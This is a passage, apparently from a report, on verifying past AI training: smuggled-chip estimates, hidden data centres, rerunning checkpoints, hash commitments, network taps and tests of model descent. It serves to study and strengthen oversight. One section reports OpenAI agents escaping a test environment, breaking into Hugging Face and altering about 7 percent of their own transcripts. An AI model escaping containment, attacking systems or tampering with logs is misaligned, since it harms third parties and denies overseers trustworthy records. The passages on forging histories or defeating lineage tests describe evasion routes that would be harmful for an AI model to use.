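Export licences are a less direct record than sales. Since January 2026 the United States has decided case by case whether to license sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. A licence shows how many chips a company may ship, so investigators would still need delivery records to learn how many it shipped.

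Customs data record actual shipments but are often ambiguous. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four and a half times as much as a year earlier. The equipment could have been for Malaysia's new data centres or on its way to China. Comparing the exporting and importing countries' figures for the same trade is more informative. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling. The method fails if smugglers mislabel goods on arrival as well as on departure, and some have labelled shipments as tea or toys.

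The chips a state makes itself are harder to check from abroad, as Libya's chemical shells were. China makes some of its own AI chips, and to check those, investigators would need access to its factories or to the foreign companies that supply the factories' machines.

Scrapped chips cause the same problem as Iran's broken centrifuges. At one failure every 30 minutes, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have 8,640 failures in 180 days. Most would probably not destroy a chip, but an owner could claim that many had. Inspectors could ask to see the broken chips and compare their serial numbers with sales records. If the owner had already recycled them, the recycler's records would be the next best evidence.

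### What is known about smuggled chips

American export controls have created a real case of undeclared chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have sent them there through other countries. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. In one, universities and research institutes acquire the chips directly.

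The case of Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, is an example of a material balance for chips. According to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia catalogued equipment containing about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but this remains an allegation, and Epoch AI allowed that none may have.

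*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated the scale of smuggling in 2024 by extrapolating from known cases. It modelled shell companies that re-export small batches of chips and cloud companies that serve as fronts for larger batches. Epoch AI's later estimate includes 2025. The table also includes an estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk that builds on the CNAS figure. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one.

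| Source | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk, as given by Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumed the share was probably about 25 percent but could be from 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases amounted to 200,000 chips, a detection rate of 80 percent would mean a total of 250,000, and a rate of 10 percent would mean 2 million.

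Epoch AI also calculated the total by estimating how many dealers in China sold restricted chips and how many chips each sold. The median was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the cases of diversion. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because both calculations rely heavily on press investigations and include some of the same chips.

For a ceiling test, uncertainty about the number of smuggled chips would matter far more than uncertainty about utilization. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, 13 times the number of chips in the illustration. Over 180 days at 35 percent utilization, 1.3 million H100-equivalents could perform about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers, so this total is not an estimate of any one training run.

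These figures describe what outsiders know, and the Chinese government may know much more. The smugglers are trying to deceive American exporters and officials, and selling the chips inside China is legal. Under an agreement, China could order its companies to declare the smuggled chips. The other side would struggle to check those declarations against sales records, because the manufacturer's records would name a customer in another country. CNAS recommends that exporters notify the US government of each export, re-export and change of owner, which would make the chips easier to trace.

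### Rented chips and hidden data centres

A state can also train models on chips it does not own. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data. They planned to build models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home. This did not require smuggling chips into China, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate does not cover such cases.

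A ceiling based only on a state's own chips could be much too low, because the state could also rent computing. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an online analysis, estimates that customers can rent about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. This figure is rough because it comes from subtracting sales to China, sales to companies without cloud services, and capacity reserved for leading American developers.

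Rented computing at least leaves records with another company, but these help only if the company knows who its customer really is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses American computing unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. A developer could also split a training run across several cloud companies so that none sees all of it.

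A state may keep some of its chips in a data centre it never declared. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that outsiders could not identify a data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents by its 1-megawatt power draw. Large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses use similar amounts of power. The study cites an earlier estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is too many to inspect. A data centre that generated its power on site would not appear in a utility's records.

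Even a site this small could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 18 months at the H100's 16-bit peak speed and 35 percent utilization, four-fifths of the estimate for GPT-4. Scher and Thiergart think searching for data centres might work if only those with more than about 50,000 chips mattered. They give it a supporting role because a state could hide chips among other computers or combine several smaller sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, for one large run.

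*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It concludes that this would be possible but difficult. Investigators would probably have the best chance of finding the site during construction, because few companies make suitable pressure vessels and tracking signals show where cable-laying ships have been. A finished site would be much harder to detect, although maintenance visits might reveal it. According to the paper, mines and other underground sites would be more practical for an evader because technicians could reach the hardware.

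For a past period, this means searching archives as well as physical sites. Investigators could use old satellite images of construction, as they did at Yongbyon, along with ship tracks and suppliers' records of orders for specialised cooling and power equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest using such leads to choose which sites to inspect, and also checking declared data centres for hidden rooms.

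### Better algorithms and small stocks

The IAEA's significant quantity of HEU has a physical basis and stays the same from year to year, but the computing needed for a given level of AI ability falls as developers find more efficient ways to train models. If that requirement halved every year, then after three years 12,500 hidden chips could do what once took 100,000. A stock that investigators had dismissed as an acceptable error could then become a serious threat. Scher and Thiergart list progress in algorithms among the core difficulties of verification.

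Erben and colleagues defend using compute only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, and would leave less compute-intensive models to other rules. The compute used for leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a fixed stock of hidden chips would fall further and further behind. This is a good defense for a regulator concerned mainly with the leading models. It is weaker for a treaty that caps the size of training runs, because the largest declared runs would stop growing while better algorithms kept increasing what the hidden chips could do.

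Another response is to monitor smaller stocks of chips as algorithms improve. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report says that most ordinary processors and consumer graphics chips are too weak to need monitoring for now, but that states will eventually have to change what they count as AI computing. Monitoring smaller stocks would be expensive because there are far more small data centres than large ones. States also cannot apply a lower threshold to past years if nobody recorded the smaller stocks at the time.

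In the forged-key case, any hidden run must have used methods that existed during the 18 months, so investigators could judge which gaps mattered from the efficiency of methods known at the time, with an allowance for any the state had kept secret. But later methods can still improve a model trained then, often with little additional computing. Erben and colleagues calculate that one late stage in training Tülu 405B, a model based on Llama 3.1 405B, took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model. That stage raised the average test score only from 58.2 to 61.2, but it used as much computing as a single H100 can do in about 17 days at 35 percent utilization.

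## Reconstructing past training runs from records

A computing ceiling limits how much undeclared training could have taken place, but investigators need the records of a declared run to confirm that it happened as described. With some of these records, an inspector can repeat part of the training and check whether it gives the same result, a test that nuclear inspectors never had.

### What a training run leaves behind

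During training, chips process the data in small batches. After each batch, the software adjusts the model's weights slightly, which completes one step. A large run can take millions of steps. The table lists the main records a run leaves. Developers set their own retention periods, so the third column is an estimate based on each record's size and purpose.

| Record | Usual holder | Likely to survive | Ease of forgery | Possible checks |
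|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job schedule (which job used which chips, and when) | Data centre operator or cloud company | Months to years | Easy for the operator | Power readings, bills |
| Chip telemetry (each chip's power, temperature and activity) | Operator | Days to months in full detail | Easy to edit, hard to keep consistent across thousands of chips | Separate power meters, cooling records |
| Experiment log (settings and test results during the run) | Developer | Years | Easy, unless checkpoints survive | Rerunning part of the training |
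| Checkpoints | Developer | Years for the final one, often much less for the rest | Hard | Rerunning the steps between them |
| Data manifest (which data the model saw, in what order) | Developer | Years for the list, less for the data | Easy, unless checkpoints survive | Rerunning, purchase and download records |
| Code history | Developer, sometimes a hosting company | Years | Easy if the developer has the only copy | The host's copy, staff messages |
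| Bills | Utility or cloud company, and the customer | Years | Hard if the two companies are independent | The other company's accounts |

Checkpoints are the most useful of these records and among the most expensive to keep. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang calculated that one copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes. A hundred copies would take up about 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large data centre, but a developer who saved a copy every few steps would soon have reason to delete the old ones.

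Full recordings of network traffic are even less likely to survive. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, cites a US rule for federal agencies that was in force until May 2026. Even at the strictest of the rule's four levels, agencies had to keep full recordings for only 72 hours. In the forged-key case, investigators would want traffic from up to 18 months earlier.

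### Rerunning the steps between two checkpoints

Training is almost a fixed calculation. The weights at one checkpoint, the settings and the next batches of data together determine the next checkpoint. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using this to verify international rules on AI training. The developer keeps a "training transcript", which contains the settings, the data in order and a series of checkpoints. An inspector picks two successive checkpoints, loads the earlier one, trains it on the listed batches and compares the result with the later one. The segment passes if:

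distance between the recorded and recomputed weights < ε

Here ε is a small tolerance, needed because chips round their results and do not always add numbers in the same order, so two faithful runs of the same steps differ slightly.

Shavit adapted the test from Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 method for settling who owns a model. In an ownership dispute, a thief has the final weights but not the training history that produced them. Under a treaty, the developer itself might cheat, and it has the true history and can edit it. A state might also be willing to use more computing power on a forgery than went into the original run. Shavit therefore considered the treaty problem harder and left a provably secure solution to later research.

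By then, other researchers had published successful attacks on Proof-of-Learning. *OVIG* (2026) explains that attacks can exploit a generous tolerance, especially when the inspector reruns many steps at once. Its method compares gradients, which are the adjustments that training calculates at each step, and sets the tolerance from the variation seen in honest runs.

Another approach is to make training exactly repeatable, so that no tolerance is needed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. *OVIG* describes exact repetition as difficult to deploy where developers have optimised training for speed. Both may be right, since results from eight chips don't reliably predict results from a cluster of many thousands. Cankaya instead proposes recording the details that determine the order of the additions,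 so that a different computer can imitate the rounding. He has demonstrated this when running a finished 4-billion-parameter model, but not when training one. For a past run, investigators would have to rely on the settings the developer used and recorded at the time.

Shavit also anticipated that a developer might report one long run as several short ones, each starting from weights that the developer claims are random. He proposes requiring every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed, so that an inspector can check them. Investigators could not impose that requirement on runs that have already finished.

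Developers will not want to give inspectors their weights and data. Shavit suggests using a small cluster of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer loads the records there, and the inspector learns only whether they pass. Baker and colleagues include reruns of this kind in their sensor-based layer of verification. They list two unsolved problems: building clusters that both sides can physically secure, and detecting code and data that a state has designed to pass a partial rerun.

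### How many segments to check

Rerunning everything would cost as much as the original training, so inspectors would check a random sample of segments. If a fraction f of the segments is false and inspectors check k of them, then:

probability of finding at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With 1 percent of segments false and 300 checks, this gives:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.049 ≈ 0.95

The same reasoning applied to the sample of yellowcake drums in Libya. Cankaya gives the results for other sample sizes.

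| Segments checked | Chance of detection if 1 percent are false | Chance of detection if 0.1 percent are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 300 | 95.1 percent | 25.9 percent |
| 1,000 | 99.996 percent | 63.2 percent |
| 3,000 | almost 100 percent | 95.0 percent |

The number of checks needed does not depend on the length of the run, which makes sampling attractive for very large runs. But 1 percent of a large run is still a lot of computing. Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 1 percent of that is 4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP that Shavit gives for all of GPT-3, a leading model of 2020. If the chips did other work during the false segments, they could have trained a model the size of GPT-3.

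The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false segment. If forgeries pass half the time, the probability that 300 checks detect at least one is only 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78 percent.

Sampling also saves little computing unless the developer kept many checkpoints. If a run of a million steps has a checkpoint every 100 steps, it can be divided into 10,000 segments, and rerunning 300 of them repeats 3 percent of the computing. For a 405-billion-parameter model, those checkpoints would take up at least 8,100 terabytes, even without the additional data needed to resume training. If the developer kept a checkpoint only every 10,000 steps, there are just 100 segments, and inspectors would have to rerun 95 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding a single false one.

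*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a record that a verifier could check with substantially less work than repeating the training run. The paper states this property without demonstrating it, and predicts that the work would grow in proportion to the length of the training.

### Runs that nobody declared

Rerunning segments can show that the declared runs took place as described, but it provides no evidence about undeclared ones.

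Shavit's full proposal is meant to cover both by adding a log to each chip. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would save a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce a transcript that explains each fingerprint. If the owner cannot explain one, the chip may have been used for an undeclared run.

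Shavit calculated that for an owner with 100,000 H100 chips and a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP, 771 chip inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run well over the limit within 30 days of its end. For a limit about 13 times higher, 60 inspections would be enough. He estimated that monitoring ten million faster chips worldwide at the lower limit would need about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021.

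These figures assume that the logs are genuine. In the forged-key case, a state could have signed false fingerprints. Shavit accepted that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's security features, but he expected most such attacks to damage the chip in ways that inspectors would notice. A software weakness might let someone extract the key without damaging the chip.

Investigators would then have to rely on the ceiling and on independent power or network records. They would have to treat any amount of computing that the verified runs did not account for as the possible size of an undeclared run.

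### Why a commitment must be as old as the run

Suppose a state trained a prohibited model and now wants to hide it. After the key theft comes to light, it trains a permitted model on the same number of chips, saves every checkpoint, and presents this run as what the chips were doing a year earlier. Every segment would pass a rerun because the training really happened, even though the claimed date is false.

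Inspectors can detect later changes to a record if the developer published a commitment to it during the run. A commitment is a short string that a hash function computes from a file of any size. Changing the file changes the string, and finding another file with the same string is impractical. The developer can therefore keep the file secret, but cannot later replace it without detection. A string published only after inspectors ask is not evidence of what existed earlier.

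The inspectors must also choose segments after the commitment, since a developer who knew which ones they would check could falsify the others. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer saves checkpoints throughout each pass over the data, combines their hashes into one at the end of the pass, and records it on a public ledger. A random number generated afterward determines which segments to check. The developer keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest.

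This reduces storage to at most one pass's checkpoints plus the selected segments. But it would work poorly for re-baselining, because investigators who later distrusted the original checks could not draw a new sample from the deleted checkpoints.

Shavit suggested that developers also commit to their settings and data before training starts, so that they could not later invent a history to fit a known result. He saw no obvious way to do this for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because much of the training data is produced during the run.

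If a key is stolen, how much of this evidence investigators can still trust depends on where the chips' fingerprints were stored. In one of the two methods Shavit describes, each chip keeps them in its own protected memory. If the chip is also the only source of their dates, anyone who can forge its logs can invent both the records and the dates, leaving investigators with nothing to rely on.

In the other arrangement, the chip signs each fingerprint and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. If the key is stolen, inspectors can't be sure that the chip sent a given fingerprint, but the server's log still records when it arrived. A cheating state would therefore have to prepare its false history during the real run, without knowing which segments inspectors would later choose. This is much harder than rewriting the history afterwards, though a state that planned to cheat from the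 start could attempt it.

### A zero-knowledge blueprint

Two proposals from 2026 aim to create stronger records without relying on the AI chips' signatures. One, by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. They cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a whole training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. Their design would avoid most of this expense by proving only small random samples of the calculation.

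The developer would first publish hashes of the model's design, its starting weights and the training data. During the run, the software would hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. An auditor could later pick a step and ask for a proof that the published values follow from the declared calculation. Each proof could also update a running total of FLOP and show that the total was still below a declared limit.

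All these hashes would come from the developer, who could invent a consistent set for a calculation that never took place. The design therefore adds a network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable. The auditor's tap would hash the messages between servers, and the developer's account would have to match those hashes. A version that is easier to install would replace the tap with a network card that has its own signing key. A stolen card key would cause the same problem as the stolen chip key.

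Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the system would add $2 million to $10 million to the cost of a $100 million run, mostly to make the training exactly repeatable. They think a working proof of concept is possible in about 36 months. Nobody has built the system, and they list 13 open problems. They say nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the part of training that calculates how to adjust the weights) for a model with even a million parameters. If such a proof turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

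The cost estimate is also optimistic for some large clusters. One common way of dividing a model among chips loses 64 to 89 percent of its communication speed when results must be exactly repeatable, and the proposed solution is software that nobody has written. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or sparse models such as the large Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

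The blueprint is better suited to checking a run in progress than to reconstructing an old one. It budgets for storing the weights from about 100 steps at a time. Checking steps from a year earlier would require the developer to have kept all the weights, or enough checkpoints and settings to reproduce them exactly.

### A record of network traffic

Cankaya's design relies much more on the taps. They would sit on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside and hash all traffic without interpreting it. Both states would receive the hashes, record when they arrived, and keep their own copies. The data centre's owner would store the original traffic. The other state could later pick hashes at random and require the owner to explain them.

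The owner would do this in a sealed computing environment inside the data centre. At least three sets of computers, from the owner, the inspecting state and a third party, would match the stored traffic to the hashes and rerun the work. They would release a result only if their outputs matched. An owner who could not produce the traffic would fail the check, so deleting records would not safely hide a violation. Inspectors could also recheck old traffic with better software, so a cheating state would have to anticipate methods that did not yet exist.

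This would be strong evidence in the forged-key case, because it would not depend on the AI chips' signatures and both states would have their own dates for the hashes. It would also help to reveal undeclared work, because the owner would have to explain any traffic that inspectors selected, including traffic from jobs missing from the declaration. But it would not reveal a data centre without taps.

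Cankaya's goals are for the equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent, and for states to be able to install it within weeks or months. Ordinary network taps are already in commercial use, and the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse has used 60 devices to record its traffic. The complete system does not exist. Engineers still have to test the arrangement in which rival states' processors check each other, and one of the filters against hidden messages has not been built in the form he thinks a treaty would need.

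Training is also harder to monitor than answering customers' questions. A model answering questions may run on a few hundred chips, and the text it receives and produces passes through a cable that is easy to tap. To monitor training, monitors would have to place taps around the whole cluster or record the much faster internal connections that carry updates to the model. It is still uncertain whether states could record those internal connections quickly and at a realistic cost. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks experts to point out its mistakes.

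### How OpenAI reconstructed a security incident

OpenAI recently had to reconstruct its own past in detail. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) escaped from an isolated test environment at the company and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI investigated the agents' behaviour and did not try to measure computing. The conditions were also far better than those of an arms-control inspection, because the company was investigating itself and most of the records were only weeks old.

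In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI gives the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | Earliest related activity, during a training run |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to investigate, but they let the test continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff shut down a compromised server and preserve its storage |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
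| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious internal activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that the activity is probably related to the break-in |

OpenAI needed outside information to learn that it was responsible for the break-in, and it did so seven days after the break-in ended and 73 days after the earliest related activity. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled.

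Missing records were only part of the reason for the delay. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. Staff had already discovered in June that agents in one test were exchanging messages, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how important this was. As with South Africa's oversized stock of HEU, people had the relevant facts but did not draw the conclusion.

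OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, as OpenAI (2026) announced in July. It also invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. From these, three researchers worked out that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack.

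The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They returned once to clarify how OpenAI had assembled the data, and again because the set of transcripts was incomplete. Even the fuller set lacked some relevant messages and actions, and the researchers had to reconstruct some of the times. Inspectors in South Africa also had to ask for more records than they were first offered.

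The agents had also altered parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. METR found only small alterations, but they show why a log should not be treated as independent evidence if the system under investigation can change it. The three investigators had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The investigators could not explain why many of the agents under investigation had stopped early on 12 July.

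Their work mostly covered the week from 7 to 13 July, so they did not check OpenAI's account of the activity in May. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes it.

The investigation did not establish which training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI reports that it trained the model mainly responsible, a research model, while agents had unintended access to the internet and to one another's messages. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether such behaviour comes from particular reinforcement learning runs, and accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

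## What a trained model reveals about its own history

A developer chooses which training records to keep and can alter them before inspectors arrive. In North Korea, the waste samples were valuable because the operators had not prepared them as evidence and could not change their isotopes. A model's weights might provide similar evidence, since every stage of training changes them. Researchers have used weights and outputs to investigate whether one model descends from another, what data a model was trained on, and roughly how much computing the training required.

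### Descent from another model

Developers start a new language model from random weights. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, which could be in any order without changing the model's answers. The random starting weights determine their actual order, and ordinary further training does not change it.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether two models started from separate random weights. It compares each hidden unit in one model with every unit in the corresponding layer of the other and finds the best one-to-one pairing. In related models, unit 1 usually pairs with unit 1 and unit 2 with unit 2, whereas in independent models the pairing is random. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability that independent models would agree at least this closely.

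The researchers tried the test on 21 public models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. According to public documentation, 69 of the pairs were related, and the test identified all 69. These included Llama 2 and its descendant Llemma, even though Llemma had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test correctly classified them as independent.

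A state could defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units. Zhu and colleagues devised a more robust version that pairs the two models' units twice, each time using a different set of internal values. A shuffle that leaves a model's outputs unchanged should rearrange both sets in the same way, so if the two pairings agree, the models are related. This version still worked when the researchers retrained one of a model's internal blocks from scratch. It also worked on pruned models, from which developers have removed parts, and showed which layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1 8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

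*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) measures how much various changes to a model weaken the evidence of its descent from another. Its score is close to 1 for closely related models and close to 0 for independent ones. Among small language models, the lowest score for a descendant was 0.855, after pruning 70 percent of its weights, and the highest score for an unrelated model was 0.004. Extensive further training had a larger effect. CodeLlama, a programming model descended from Llama 2, scored only 0.336, though seven independent models all scored below 0.001. If developers merge models by averaging their weights, the score can show partial descent but not which parts came from which model.

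Thakur and Khoury also tried to hide a model's descent, using a very small network. Lowering the score to the detection threshold reduced the network's performance by 1.5 percent, and pushing the score reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12 percent. A state hiding a prohibited model might accept either loss, and a better attack might reduce performance less. *AttnDiff* (2026) found that aggressive pruning makes some other weight-based tests fail altogether. A match is therefore much stronger evidence that a model descends from another than the lack of a match is that it doesn't.

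Some tests also report false matches. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) found that an earlier method could not reliably distinguish direct descent from resemblance within a model family. A public dispute in South Korea in January 2026 concerned this kind of evidence. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, a chief executive named Ko alleged that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B model from a Chinese one. He cited a 96.8 percent similarity in some of the parameters that rescale values inside the network. Upstage responded the next day by publicly presenting its training logs and checkpoints, KoreaTechDesk reported. Thakur and Khoury found that independently trained models share some structure in weights other than these rescaling parameters, and their test removes that structure before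 comparing models.

### Training data and its order

Investigators could check a declared list of training data by testing whether the developers trained on a particular text. A model tends to assign higher probability to text from its training data, but the difference is usually tiny for a single text. Researchers measure these tests by their AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

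*CheckMIABench* (2026) compared texts from before and after one point in the training of the Pythia models, so the two groups differed only in whether the model had been trained on them yet. None of the tests did significantly better than guessing on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) also covered later stages of training, and its best AUC was 0.68. Curated mathematical text was the easiest to detect. These results are far too weak to prove that a developer used one forbidden document.

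The order of the data leaves a clearer trace, because investigators can combine the evidence from a huge number of texts. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used the tendency of models to retain more from the later part of training. They measured the probability a model assigned to each training text and correlated it with the text's position in the training order. The correlation was usually between 0.001 and 0.1. With a correlation of 0.01, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of texts:

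test statistic ≈ correlation × √(number of texts)

10,000 texts: 0.01 × 100 = 1

1,000,000 texts: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

A value of 1 could easily be chance, but chance would produce a value of 10 less than once in 10²² trials.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other developers had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. In the three weakest cases, further training had badly damaged the model's performance on its original kind of data. The researchers could still detect the order of one OLMo model's first pass through the data after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, although they needed 256 million tokens of queries.

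The test also exposed an apparently false declaration, probably an innocent one. According to the documentation for one Pythia model, its developers used a version of the dataset without duplicates. But the model's outputs matched the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). In a treaty dispute, investigators could check a declared data list the same way.

However, the p-values are valid only if the developers shuffled the data. A state that invented its list after training could find which texts the model assigned the highest probability and put them last. Investigators would therefore need the state to have committed to the order before the run. Even a genuine match shows only that the model, or an earlier model it was built from, was trained on the declared data. It does not rule out additional data or an undeclared starting model.

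The internal values a model calculates while processing text can also reveal the order of its training stages. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model in six stages and recovered their order from these values. The order remained detectable after 30 more training passes over all the data mixed together. Investigators could use such a test to check the declared sequence of fine-tuning, but they would need examples of the data from each stage.

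### Distillation from a hidden teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A student that starts from new random weights inherits none of the teacher's weights. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments, such students scored about 0.002, the same as unrelated models. A state could therefore train a prohibited model and distill it into a permitted one that no weight-based descent test would link to it.

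Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, looked for the teacher's influence in the probabilities that the student assigns to text. They compared the student with an earlier version of itself:

score for a teacher = log-probability of its text under the student − log-probability under the earlier version

The candidate with the highest average score is the most likely teacher. The method identified the correct teacher for all 19 students that the researchers trained themselves. It also picked the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from it. It failed for all seven when the researchers had only R1's final answers, without the reasoning. Giving the teacher unusual instructions also cut the success rate, from 100 percent to 50 percent in one experiment.

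It is harder to decide whether any of the candidates was the teacher. Rawat and colleagues set a detection threshold using known cases and got 83 percent of decisions right for new students of familiar teachers. For unfamiliar teachers they got 61 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the true teacher was not among the candidates, the method wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

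Investigators looking for an undeclared model could not obtain text from a teacher they did not know about. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes a method that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's, though it still tests for a particular suspected teacher. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) also worked from a list of candidate teachers, and found that shared word sequences were an unreliable clue and grammatical patterns were a better one.

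### Computing inferred from ability

Scaling laws relate a model's errors to the computing used to train it. In the simplest form:

log(error) = a + b × log(training compute)

Models trained with more computing make fewer errors. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained small models with up to 10²² FLOP each and used them to forecast the test results of its largest model, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Investigators could do the reverse by measuring a model's ability and estimating how much computing its training took.

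Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, an analysis for Epoch AI, found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. This gives a rough formula:

implied compute ≈ declared compute × 10^(points above the trend ÷ 12)

A model that scored 12 points above the trend would appear to have used ten times its declared compute. But an error of 6 points changes the estimate by a factor of about three. A single test also becomes useless once models answer nearly every question correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this by combining many tests into one scale, without assuming any relation between ability and compute.

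The trend also differs between developers. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that families of models differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) therefore estimates separate effects for developer, date and compute. Investigators would find it hard to estimate the developer effect for a secretive laboratory without relying on its own figures.

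Better algorithms cause the largest uncertainty. Participants in the discussion of an online post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, disagreed about how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. One thought an estimate of threefold per year was too low, while some of the post's results implied 16- to 26-fold. Over 18 months, a yearly factor of 3 becomes about 5, and a factor of 16 becomes 64. Distillation can also raise a student model's ability with little compute. An unexpectedly able model is therefore a reason to ask questions, but investigators can infer the minimum compute used only if they know the most efficient methods available to the state.

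### Weights or query access

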